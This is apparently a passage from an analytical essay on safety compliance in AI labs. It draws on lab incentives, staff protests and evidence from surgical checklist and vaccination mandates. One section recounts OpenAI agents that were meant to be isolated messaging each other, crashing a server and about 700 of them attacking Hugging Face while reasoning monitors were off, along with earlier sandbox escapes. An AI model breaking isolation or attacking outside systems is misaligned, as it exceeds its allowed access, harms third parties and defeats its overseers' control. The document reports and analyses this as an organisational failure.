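Cabana and colleagues describe a similar problem with advising patients to stop smoking. Such advice may raise the share who quit from 3% to only 5%, which is hard for one doctor to notice. She would need to compare about 1,500 patients she had advised with 1,500 she had not to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Her impression that the advice rarely works would be accurate, but it would be a bad reason to stop giving it, because the small increase is very valuable across a population.

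A record of experiments without accidents is also weak evidence of safety, like the office workers' record of security shortcuts that had never caused a visible leak. After n independent runs without an accident, a researcher can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 3/n per run (from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p). After 300 runs, she can rule out only a risk above about 1%. Ruling out a risk above one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs, and the next model may not behave like the ones she has tested.

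The people who write the rules have usually not seen the disaster either, so this argument does not prove them right. It does suggest giving more weight to objections based on what researchers can observe, such as a complaint that approvers don't read the test plans, than to assurances that nothing will go wrong, which mostly lack that basis.

Exceptions that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. One team might open a network connection because the monitoring system would catch any misuse. Another might switch off the monitoring for the same model because it believes the network is closed. Each decision is sensible given what that team knows. If nothing goes wrong, both may become routine, which sociologists call normalization of deviance. A former lab researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".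 A fixed rule would have stopped both teams, including the one with a good reason. If the teams had asked for their exceptions openly, a reviewer who saw both requests could have approved one and refused the other.

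## Resistance as a response to management: deadlines, rewards and power

The management explanation of resistance is that staff do what their organisation rewards. A researcher who openly asks for an exception to a safety rule may wait a week for the answer, and her manager decides whether that week counts against her. If he praises teams for finishing early and never asks how they got through review, she will probably stop asking for exceptions, even if she respects the rule. A lab with careless researchers should therefore look first at the deadlines its executives set and at whom they promote.

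### How a reward can undo a rule

Suppose two teams at a lab are each racing to finish a model, and the winner gets a large block of computing time. Each model needs a safety review, which takes a week to do properly and an hour to fake. If only one team fakes its review, that team wins. If both do or neither does, each has an even chance of winning.

Let V be the value of winning to a team, and D the harm that each team expects to suffer from any one empty review. Faking a review raises a team's chance of winning by 50 percentage points whatever the other team does, so it adds V/2 to the team's expected winnings and D to its expected harm. If V/2 is larger than D, both teams have a reason to fake. If both do, they have the same even chance of winning as if both had been careful, but each expects a harm of 2D, an outcome that neither team wanted and neither can prevent alone.

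Management could prevent poor safety reviews by not counting review time when teams compete on speed. Reviews would take as much effort as before, but careful teams would no longer be at a disadvantage. If reviews then improved, the rewards had probably caused the earlier problems, rather than the review form or the researchers' attitudes.

Much of the evidence that rewards matter this much comes from accidents. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw lessons for AI from earlier disasters:

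- Business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem in its 737 MAX airliner. Boeing argued that the subsystem had worked in a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in ways that pilots did not know about, and a series of fatal crashes followed.
- At Chernobyl, the power station delayed a safety test by many hours so that nearby factories could meet their end-of-quarter quotas. The test fell to a late shift that did not recognise the danger.
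- Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank badly. It then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, rates had risen and the bank collapsed.

The bank is the closest parallel to a lab, because its experts had found the problem and adjusted the test instead of fixing it. But all three cases work backwards from a disaster. Nearly every large organisation has deadlines, so an investigator will nearly always find one, and the cases leave out organisations that were just as rushed but had no accident. Kroll and colleagues also suggest that AI companies reward releases and growth while safety reviewers lack a veto. This is plausible, but they don't measure how common it is.

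### Safety culture and the Challenger launch

Safety culture is an organisation's shared habits and expectations about how to weigh safety against other goals. Researchers have found that organisations with good safety records, such as some in aviation, tend to investigate small irregularities, value maintenance as well as new inventions, and use failures to improve the system instead of looking for someone to blame. In such a culture, a junior pilot can overrule a senior one when necessary for safety.

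The best-known account of how a safety culture decays is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and some came back from early flights with damage the design did not allow for. Engineers examined the damage and judged it tolerable. The next shuttle returned safely, which made the next damaged ring easier to accept. Before the January 1986 launch, a few engineers warned repeatedly that the cold raised the risk of failure, but, as Kroll and colleagues recount, pressures at NASA and its contractor kept the warnings from stopping the launch. The shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

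Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of departures from the standard the normalization of deviance. Someone who uses a workaround usually knows which step she is avoiding, but once a deviation has become normal, staff can follow every current procedure and honestly report that they have complied. Threatening to punish them would do little good, because they don't think they are breaking a rule.

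The weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face look somewhat similar. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy campaign critical of OpenAI, has assembled a timeline from what the company and its researchers disclosed:

- From May 12, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages on an improvised internal board. A team at OpenAI noticed this in May but did not understand its significance.
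- On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required".
- On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on July 7.
- Around 700 agents later took part in the attack. OpenAI needed a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

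The company was not running its monitors of model reasoning on these tests. One employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which is the best evidence that staff had got used to warning signs. Still, calling this normalization of deviance is an inference. The team may have failed to understand what it saw, which is a different mistake from understanding the signs and ignoring them. Each decision may also have looked more reasonable at the time than it does now that the break-in is known.

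### Silbey's objection

A lab may not be able to improve its safety culture just by deciding to. The sociologist Susan Silbey objected in 2009 that engineers talk about culture as if it were an operating system that a company could install. In the summary by Kroll and colleagues, she sees culture as a product of an organisation's history and of who holds power in it. For example, a lab can announce that any researcher may stop a training run. But if staff remember that the last person to stop one missed a promotion, that memory will probably influence them more than the announcement.

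Attempts to appoint an official critic have the same problem. In experiments on group decisions, an assigned devil's advocate had limited effects when the dissent wasn't authentic or the others saw it as a procedural exercise. For the scrutiny to be real, a critic at a lab also needs access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

Taken too far, Silbey's objection would leave executives with nothing to do. Kroll and colleagues offer a counterexample from large technology companies, which have been quite successful at keeping their websites running. Engineers there use an "error budget". If a service should be available 99.9% of the time, it may be down for 0.1% of a 30-day month, or about 43 minutes. Once outages use up those minutes, the team delays new features, even if the product manager has promised them to a customer. Leaders can often overrule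 the delay, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards.

The budget works because leaders commit themselves before they know which launch they will have to delay. An engineer who objects to a launch can point to that commitment instead of arguing for a delay from scratch. Such a budget is harder to set for severe AI risks. Outages are frequent, easy to count and bad for business, and a company can tolerate 43 minutes of them a month. A lab can't set a similar allowance for escaped models. It could limit something countable, such as monitor alerts that nobody has examined, but we can only guess how well that would track the danger.

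### Who can say no

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent has the power to stop a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that the company had not pushed back. This is good evidence that someone at OpenAI can refuse a launch, although the public doesn't know which models were delayed or for how long.

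Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do much more. Its members are part-time, and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff. It is also unclear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier sandbox escapes, which it would need to know about to use its veto.

How executives treat their own obligations also shows staff how seriously to take a procedure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework promises a review at least once a year. By September 2026 the company had not updated it for 17 months, and the text did not reflect OpenAI's restructuring the previous October. A review may have taken place without leading to changes, but researchers with deadlines for their own forms might reasonably notice that the framework is out of date.

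### Protests by staff, 2024 to 2026

Employees of AI companies have complained publicly about their managers' priorities for several years. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on keeping advanced AI under human control, resigned and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time, according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). OpenAI dissolved his team and moved its work into other research groups.

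The protests had become much larger by July 2026, when 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. Some senior managers supported the statement too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that both companies endorsed it from their official accounts. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed its approach, although the chief scientist of Meta AI had signed.

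On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He thought that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they believe a competitor would overtake them if they stopped. Coxon was not a safety specialist but helped build the models himself, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage.

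According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), neither company immediately replied to a request for comment, but Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He added that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the blogger paddo reports Amodei's reply that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

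OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees became public on October 1. The company said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). It later said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The three employees give different accounts. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Tomek Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the outside organisation investigating the Hugging Face incident. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and said that talking to it was his job. Jasmine Wang said that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email, but that she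 had been given the access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it. Mikita Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's oversight bodies, says that the three kept to "the working norms of the time" and that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Both sides could be partly right, since a written rule may have forbidden what the three did while everyday practice allowed it. If so, colleagues who had relied on the same practice would have good reason to wonder what was allowed, and might tell outside evaluators less.

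David Robinson, who had led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced his departure two days later in an essay in *The Atlantic*. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson thinks new rules alone will not be enough, and told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the company's "culture is broken". He wants labs to resemble nuclear power plants and busy airports, which have backup systems to catch human mistakes. Silbey's objection applies here too, because a lab can copy an airport's backup systems fairly quickly but not the decades of experience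 that taught airport staff to respect them.

In late November, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some wanted to stop training new models altogether. Employees feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to a recent delay in pretraining.

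### Do researchers resist safety at all?

Many researchers want stricter rules than their employers have adopted, which fits poorly with the usual picture of a safety team restraining reckless researchers. Employees told Curi (2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*) that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. Scarce, highly paid researchers can pressure executives in ways most employees cannot.

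However, people who want stricter rules may still break the existing ones, like the imaginary researcher who borrowed a colleague's access to test her monitors. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the three dismissed employees may be a real example. Competition can also lead people to break rules they support. Signing *Pacing the Frontier* takes a minute, and the limits it might lead to would bind every company at once, whereas a safety review takes a researcher's own time and may let a rival team get ahead. Someone could sincerely want those limits and still skip a review, for the same reason that each of the two racing teams faked its review. The statement describes companies and countries as under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

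Nobody has published figures that compare how petition signers and their colleagues carry out safety reviews. A lab could make this comparison with its own records, but it would have to hide the signers' identities from managers, or the study would give staff a reason not to sign the next statement.

### How well the explanation holds up

The people who resign or speak to reporters are not a random sample of lab staff. In a company of 5,000, a view held by 1% of employees would have 50 supporters, enough to supply two dozen sources. Public protest could also understate concern, because employees with valuable shares have a reason to keep quiet and the October dismissals may have made others more cautious. The protests are therefore good evidence that serious concern exists among well-informed staff, but they do not reliably show how widespread it is.

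Executives sometimes choose caution. Besides the two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested, the company cancelled a model after testing revealed safety problems, The News International reports. These decisions are evidence against the claim that companies always put speed first. They are weaker evidence about daily work, because an executive who publicly delays a launch may still be impatient with a researcher who holds up her team for a week. In the shadow security studies, line managers knew about office workers' workarounds and accepted them for the sake of productivity, regardless of official policy.

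Starting with executives may not be enough, either. Kroll and colleagues argue that even well-designed safety practices fail if the market rewards speed and the appearance of compliance, so regulation has to supply the incentive when a company's own interests do not. Unlike Coxon, they reject the framing of AI itself as an existential threat, but they agree that competition undermines careful work. This agreement makes the diagnosis somewhat more credible because they and Coxon disagree about so much else.

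Management does not explain well why two researchers with the same manager, deadline and bonus can treat the same review very differently, as the careful reviewer and her form-filling colleague did. A lab could estimate how much management matters by having independent assessors grade a sample of reviews from many teams. Quality should vary mainly between teams with different managers if rewards and deadlines explain most of the problem, and mainly within teams if personal conviction matters more. Careful managers may also hire careful people, so the most useful cases would be researchers who change managers but keep doing the same kind of work. If the manager is the cause, the quality of their reviews should change after the move.

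## Do mandates backfire? Checklists, vaccination and two-factor login

A manager's most direct remedy is to make a safety procedure compulsory. Reactance theory predicts that some people will then evade it. Defenders of mandates reply that requests persuade too few people and take too long. Many countries have recommended flu vaccines to hospital staff for decades, yet voluntary programmes rarely vaccinate more than about 60% of them, according to *Influenza Vaccination Programs for Healthcare Personnel*. In a 2014–15 survey of 26 countries in the World Health Organization's European Region, median coverage was 29.5%.

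A mandate backfires if it leads people to take less care than a request would have. If they take the same care as before and fill in more forms, the mandate has wasted their time but has not backfired. The evidence that mandates waste time is much stronger than the evidence that they backfire.

### A checklist that seemed to halve deaths

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud at three points. Before the anaesthetic, they check items such as the patient's identity and allergies. In the "time-out" before the first cut, they introduce themselves by name and role, and the surgeon describes what could go wrong. In the "sign-out" before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that the needle and sponge counts are correct.

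*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. The study followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterwards.

| | Complications before | Complications after | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight hospitals | 11.0% | 7.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
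| Four in high-income countries | 10.3% | 7.1% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Four in low- or middle-income countries | 11.7% | 6.8% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The fall in deaths at the high-income hospitals could have been chance, but the other changes were statistically significant.

Each of these hospitals had a local leader and the support of its administration. The researchers told the leaders where their hospital's practice was weak, and each hospital adapted the checklist to its own routine. Staff had lectures or direct guidance, and the main researchers visited every site. Even so, the share of patients who received all six basic safety measures the researchers tracked rose only from 34.2% to 56.7%.

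The study had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements may have contributed to the fall in deaths. In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), the surgeon David Urbach and his colleagues argued that the fall was larger than the checklist items should have achieved even in combination, and that many of those items had been standard practice in North America for years.

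A Norwegian trial, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, is better evidence that the checklist can work. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties in two hospitals, in random order and a few weeks apart. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% in operations where the team completed all three parts. The rate was about 12.4% across all operations after the introduction, including those where the team skipped some or all of the checklist. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

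Five specialties are too few for randomisation to balance the groups. Orthopaedic operations rose from 33% of the total before the checklist to 55% after it, although the benefit remained when the researchers adjusted for this. All five specialties had also accepted an invitation to take part, so the trial tested the effect of the checklist, not of making it compulsory. Another trial, which randomised 700 patients in India, found fewer deaths but no change in the total complication rate, according to the review *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*.

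### Ontario makes it compulsory

In July 2010, Ontario's health ministry began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. The mandate covered only the reporting, but it left hospitals little choice about using the checklist. From then on, they reported using it in at least 98% of operations.

*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals during the three months before each adopted a checklist (109,341 operations) and during a three-month period starting three months after adoption (106,370 operations). The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

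Atul Gawande, a surgeon whose research team helped to develop the checklist, objected that the study was too small. In *When checklists work and when they don't*, he pointed out that a fifth of the operations were eye surgery, which patients almost always survive. Urbach and colleagues had argued that more than 200,000 operations were plenty. Both sides are partly right, because the study was large enough to rule out anything like the halving of deaths reported in 2009 but too small to reliably detect a modest benefit. Its margin of error runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.71% to 0.65%, it would have needed about 295,000 operations in each period, nearly three times as many as it had. If that fall was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

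The results contain only slight hints of a backfire. Complications rose among patients who went home the same day, and deep-vein blood clots rose from 0.03% to 0.07% of all operations. Urbach and colleagues tested many outcomes and subgroups, so a few bad results could easily be due to chance. They also relied on administrative records, which are a poor source of data on complications.

### Did anyone use the checklist?

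Lucian Leape of Harvard wrote in an editorial that the checklist probably failed in Ontario because "it was not actually used" (The Hospitalist, *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*). Nobody had watched Ontario's surgical teams to see whether they used it, but researchers have watched teams elsewhere.

The checklist is compulsory in Britain's National Health Service, and hospitals' own audits showed high compliance. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) reports on 294 operations that researchers observed in five British hospitals. Teams attempted the time-out in 87% of operations but covered all the required information in only 48%, and they attempted the sign-out in 9%. The rate of time-out attempts ranged from 42% to 100% across hospitals but did not differ significantly between surgical specialties. This fits the management explanation of resistance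 better than the idea that surgeons in some specialties are more stubborn than others.

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video of 45 operations in Copenhagen with the patients' electronic records. According to the records, teams completed 89% of the checklist items, but the video showed that they completed 47%. The records listed team introductions in 43 operations, but the video showed them in only three. The time-out has eight items and typically lasted about 40 seconds.

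The gap partly reflects strict scoring, because an item counted only if someone said it aloud at the right time. Teams checked the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, but mentioned it in only one of the 45 operations. They also counted the instruments and sponges every time, though often too early to be scored as part of the sign-out. The nurses who ticked those boxes were recording checks that had been done, but without the shared pause that the checklist was supposed to create.

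If teams in Ontario behaved like this, the mandate mostly changed the paperwork, and patients whose teams did use the full checklist may have done better. *Surgical Checklist Implementation Project*, by Mayer, Sevdalis and colleagues, found a similar pattern among 6,714 patients in five English hospitals. The complication rate was 9.7% when the team completed all three parts of the checklist and 16.9% when it completed none, although death rates did not differ significantly.

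Such comparisons can exaggerate the benefit. In a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues discuss, after the checklist became compulsory, the odds of death were 77% lower than before for patients whose teams completed it and 57% higher for patients whose teams did not use it. Teams probably skipped it in emergencies, when patients were already more likely to die, which would explain the increase better than the lack of a checklist does. Mayer and colleagues adjusted for each patient's predicted risk, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

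### Was it too early, or is the checklist weak?

Leape and Gawande also thought that Urbach and colleagues had looked for results too soon. Gawande writes that in a programme at American veterans' hospitals, deaths took three months to begin falling. But Haynes and colleagues started collecting their "after" data in the first week of checklist use and still found a large improvement. Gawande answers that change can come within weeks in a few operating rooms with eager leaders, but takes much longer across a whole province. This is plausible, though Urbach and colleagues got similar results when they tried longer and shorter periods.

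Urbach and colleagues complained in their reply to critics that few people had considered a simpler possibility, that the checklist does not do much. The Norwegian trial makes it unlikely that the checklist is useless. The most reasonable reading of the evidence is that it helps somewhat when teams use it properly, that many teams in Ontario probably didn't, and that hospitals with few deaths had less to gain anyway.

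### A voluntary programme in South Carolina

South Carolina invited all its hospitals to join a twelve-step programme to introduce the checklist, as Harvard's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths* describes. By the end of 2013, 14 had completed it. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) gives risk-adjusted death rates within 30 days of inpatient surgery.

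| | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 hospitals that completed the programme | 3.38% | 2.84% |
| 44 other hospitals | 3.50% | 3.71% |

The researchers estimated a 22% difference between the groups. Death rates had followed similar trends in both groups before the programme began, which makes the comparison fairer. But the hospitals that volunteered for the twelve steps and finished them were probably well run, and may have been improving in other ways. More than a quarter of the gap comes from a rise in deaths at the other hospitals, which the checklist cannot explain.

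Supporters of voluntary programmes often cite this result, but it also illustrates the case for mandates, which can save more lives even with a weaker effect because they cover every hospital. After three years, only 24% of the hospitals had completed the voluntary programme. If the hospitals were of equal size, a 22% reduction in deaths at a quarter of them would lower deaths across the state by about 5%. Ontario's mandate was estimated to reduce deaths across the province by 9%, but that figure is too uncertain to show that the mandate did better, since the true effect may be zero.

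Voluntary use can also fade. *Practical challenges of introducing WHO surgical checklist* reports that during a British pilot, use of the checklist fell when researchers stopped attending every operation to encourage it, and fell again after the study ended. The hospital then required a modified version in all its operating theatres, and nearly all of them eventually used it, though adoption was slow.

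Alberta required the surgical checklist and had more help from surgeons. According to Healthy Debate's *Safe surgery checklists*, the province's hospitals initially reported almost perfect use, but observers found that teams had completed the checklist properly in only 41% of operations. Surgeons led the effort to raise that rate, and each hospital received monthly results from further observations. By 2014 the observed rate was above 90%. A mandate therefore does not have to turn a procedure into box-ticking, although this one had a lot of support.

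### Flu vaccination as a condition of employment

Vaccination mandates are a harder test of reactance theory than forceful leaflets, yet they have raised uptake. *Increasing influenza vaccination coverage in healthcare workers* reviews five American studies of employers that made flu vaccination a condition of work. All five had already run campaigns, which got between 54% and 80% of staff vaccinated. Under the mandates, uptake was between 93% and 98%. No employer dismissed more than 0.14% of its staff for refusing, and at least one dismissed nobody.

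BJC HealthCare, an American hospital group, tried annual flu vaccination campaigns and then rewards for managers who raised uptake, but uptake stayed below its goal of 80%. It made vaccination mandatory in 2008, and 98.4% of its almost 26,000 staff were vaccinated. Most of the others had medical or religious exemptions. BJC dismissed eight people, according to *Maximizing influenza vaccination uptake among healthcare personnel in Israel*.

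Dismissal figures undercount the people who left because they omit anyone who resigned before the deadline. Uptake also does not measure resentment. At Virginia Mason, the Seattle medical centre that introduced the first such mandate, employee organisations resisted it, yet uptake passed 98% within four flu seasons. Staff may have had the vaccine but trusted their managers less afterwards, which would be consistent with reactance theory.

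Rules that let staff refuse can achieve nearly the same uptake. At one American employer in the review, 62% to 66% of staff were vaccinated when those who refused had to sign a form. Uptake rose to 86% when the employer added education, and was between 92% and 96% for three seasons under a state rule that unvaccinated staff had to wear a mask. These changes came one after another, so some of the rise may have had other causes.

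High uptake also does not prove that the mandate protected patients. Edmond (2019), in *Mandatory Flu Vaccine for Healthcare Workers*, argues that employers should mandate only measures with very strong evidence, which he thinks flu vaccination of staff lacked. He calculates that in a hospital where 70% of staff are already vaccinated, a 2% reduction in people working while ill would keep as much flu-like illness out of the workplace as a mandate would. Employers can check whether staff are vaccinated much more easily than whether they stay at home when ill, so a hospital that chooses its mandates by what it can count might pick the less useful one.

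### Two-factor login

Two-factor login requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. In 2023, GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, began requiring it for people who contribute code. The case is relevant to AI labs because these contributors, like AI researchers, are technically skilled and could probably find a way around a badly enforced rule.

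Even an adoption rate close to 100% is weak evidence here. The site can shut out anyone who refuses, so nearly everyone still contributing will have complied. Better evidence would be how many contributors left and whether account thefts fell. Two-factor login also usually requires little attention. But someone who absent-mindedly approves a login request she did not make defeats the purpose of the rule, and the system records a correct login.

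### Can anyone check that it happened?

High reported compliance is better evidence of success for a vaccine mandate than for a checklist mandate. Ontario's hospitals reported at least 98% compliance with the checklist, and BJC reached 98.4% with its vaccine mandate. The person who gives an injection normally records it, and the vaccine works whether or not the recipient is paying attention. But the record of a checklist comes from a member of the team that was supposed to do it, and the discussion is of little use if nobody listens.

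This suggests that mandates may work when an act is discrete and easy to verify, and fail when its value depends on attention, which would reconcile the evidence. An act is verifiable if someone who was not there can later tell whether a person did it properly, using evidence that the person did not write. Vaccination and two-factor login are verifiable in this way, but a conversation before surgery is not unless there is a camera or an observer in the room.

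The comparison is far from a clean experiment, because the mandates differed in other ways:

- A nurse who refused the vaccine could lose her job, whereas Ontario's scheme relied on publishing hospitals' figures.
- Staff needed one vaccine a year, but surgical teams had to repeat the checklist at every operation, which uses much more of their compliance budget.
- Researchers judged the vaccine mandates mainly by uptake and the checklist mandate by deaths, which is a much tougher standard.

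The Danish videos allow a rough test, within a single mandate, of whether mandates work better for concrete acts. Møller and colleagues divided the checklist into 20 procedural checks, such as confirming the patient's identity, and eight communication prompts, such as discussing concerns about recovery. The average completion rate was 45% for both kinds. But the scores measured only what people said. Teams did the physical tasks that Møller and colleagues mention, such as counting sponges, even when they didn't say the required words, which fits the proposed rule.

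A mandate tends to secure the part of a procedure that someone checks. In Ontario that part was a tick, while in Alberta it was closer to the team's conversation itself. Alberta's teams came to use the checklist properly in most operations, at least by the observers' standard, and this counts against the claim that mandates fail when a procedure depends on attention.

### Five lab procedures

The same test gives different answers for different rules in an AI lab.

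| Procedure | What independent evidence can establish | What it usually misses | Likely result of a mandate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a security key to reach model weights | Which key opened which files, and when | Whether the key's owner was the one using it | Good |
| Running model-written code in a sandbox | Which connections the system allowed or blocked | Whether the sandbox was strict enough for this experiment | Good |
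| Running standard capability tests | Which tests ran and how the model scored | Whether the team tried hard to bring out the model's full ability | Mixed |
| Reviewing a model before staff use it | Who signed, and which files they opened | Whether they thought about what they read | Mostly paperwork |
| Reporting incidents | The reports that staff filed | Incidents that nobody reported | Poor |

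These predictions extrapolate from hospitals and assume the lab does nothing except announce the rule. Incident reporting comes last because a missing report looks the same as a week without incidents. Monitoring software can catch some of what people leave out, but only if it recognises the problem.

A lab can make some procedures easier to verify by changing what it asks for. For example, it could use a review form to ask a researcher to identify the most worrying action in a model's recorded sessions and explain what caused it, instead of having her tick a box to confirm she has read them. Someone else could then look up the action and judge the explanation. This would fail if she had another model write the answer, so the lab would occasionally need to talk to her about it.

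### A trial that could settle it

Ontario combined a mandate with no required team training, while South Carolina combined an invitation with a twelve-step programme. Comparing them cannot show whether compulsion or lack of help was responsible for the disappointing result in Ontario. Urbach and colleagues called for trials that randomise whole hospitals, and such a trial could separate the two by assigning each hospital to one of four conditions:

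| | No extra help | Training and local adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| **Request** | Hospitals receive the checklist and may use it | Close to South Carolina |
| **Mandate** | Close to Ontario | A combination much like Alberta's |

Cameras would record a random sample of operations in every hospital, and assessors who did not know which hospitals had a mandate or training would score them. The analysis would have to include hospitals that declined the request, because counting only the volunteers would make the request look more effective than it was. If mandates backfire, hospitals under a mandate should score lower than hospitals that received a request and the same amount of help. If Gawande is right, a mandate should raise scores much more with training than without it. If verification is what matters, mandates should improve the physical checks more than the discussions.

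With about 100 hospitals, as in the Ontario study, the trial would have 25 in each condition. If the hospitals' average scores had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point difference between mandates and requests overall. It would have the same chance of detecting that mandates work better with training if training increased the mandate's effect by about 22 points. Deaths would be too rare to serve as the main outcome.

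An AI lab could run a smaller version whenever it introduces a review. It could randomly choose which teams must complete the review from the start and which are only invited to for the first few months, and give both groups the same training. The lab could plant a harmless anomaly in some of the recorded sessions and count how many teams reported it, treating teams that skipped the review as having missed it. If the teams under a mandate filed more reviews but found no more anomalies than the invited teams, the mandate would have produced only paperwork, and if they found fewer, it would have backfired.

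## Does the wording of a rule matter? Reasons, tone and choice

Rewording the announcement of a compulsory procedure takes little effort, so even a small gain in compliance would be worth having. The meta-analyses of health messages found that forceful wording tends to irritate people slightly. In the 1994 experiment with dots of light, participants internalized a dull task more readily when they heard a good reason for it. Neither result shows which reason a lab should give, or how much difference it would make to people with work to finish.

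### One rule in four forms

Suppose researchers at a lab may open a network connection for a model during an experiment but must close it afterwards. Closing it takes seconds, but people sometimes forget, and the logs record when they do. The lab could remind them in at least four ways.

| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Bare command | Close the network connection when your experiment ends. |
| Command with a reason | Close the network connection when your experiment ends, because a model that is still running can use it. |
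| Appeal to those at risk | Close the network connection when your experiment ends. An open connection puts people outside the lab at risk. |
| Appeal to law and policy | Close the network connection when your experiment ends. Our published safety framework requires it, and California law binds us to that framework. |

The reason in the second version also helps with cases the rule does not mention. A researcher who pauses her experiment overnight has not ended it, so the bare command doesn't apply. But she can work out from the reason that she should close the connection if the model is still running. She learns from the legal version who requires the step, but not what it is for. That version would also be true only at a company whose framework contains the rule.

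Nobody seems to have compared all four forms in one experiment, so the evidence comes from studies that tested one or two of them.

### Signs above the soap

Grant and Hofmann (2011), in *It's Not All About Me*, compared three signs in an American hospital. One read "Hand hygiene prevents you from catching diseases", and another replaced "you" with "patients". The hospital's managers had written the third, "Gel in, wash out", which is close to a bare command.

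In the first experiment, Grant and Hofmann randomly assigned one of the signs to each of 66 soap and gel dispensers. A team that did not know the hypothesis weighed the bags inside to measure how much staff had used in two weeks. Nine months later, the researchers put the two longer signs in eight other units of the same hospital. Observers with nursing qualifications secretly recorded whether staff cleaned their hands before and after contact with patients.

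| Sign | Soap or gel used, before | Soap or gel used, after | Hands cleaned, before | Hands cleaned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gel in, wash out" | 38.2% | 40.1% | – | – |
| Protects you | 35.5% | 34.0% | 80.0% | 79.7% |
| Protects patients | 37.3% | 54.2% | 80.7% | 89.2% |

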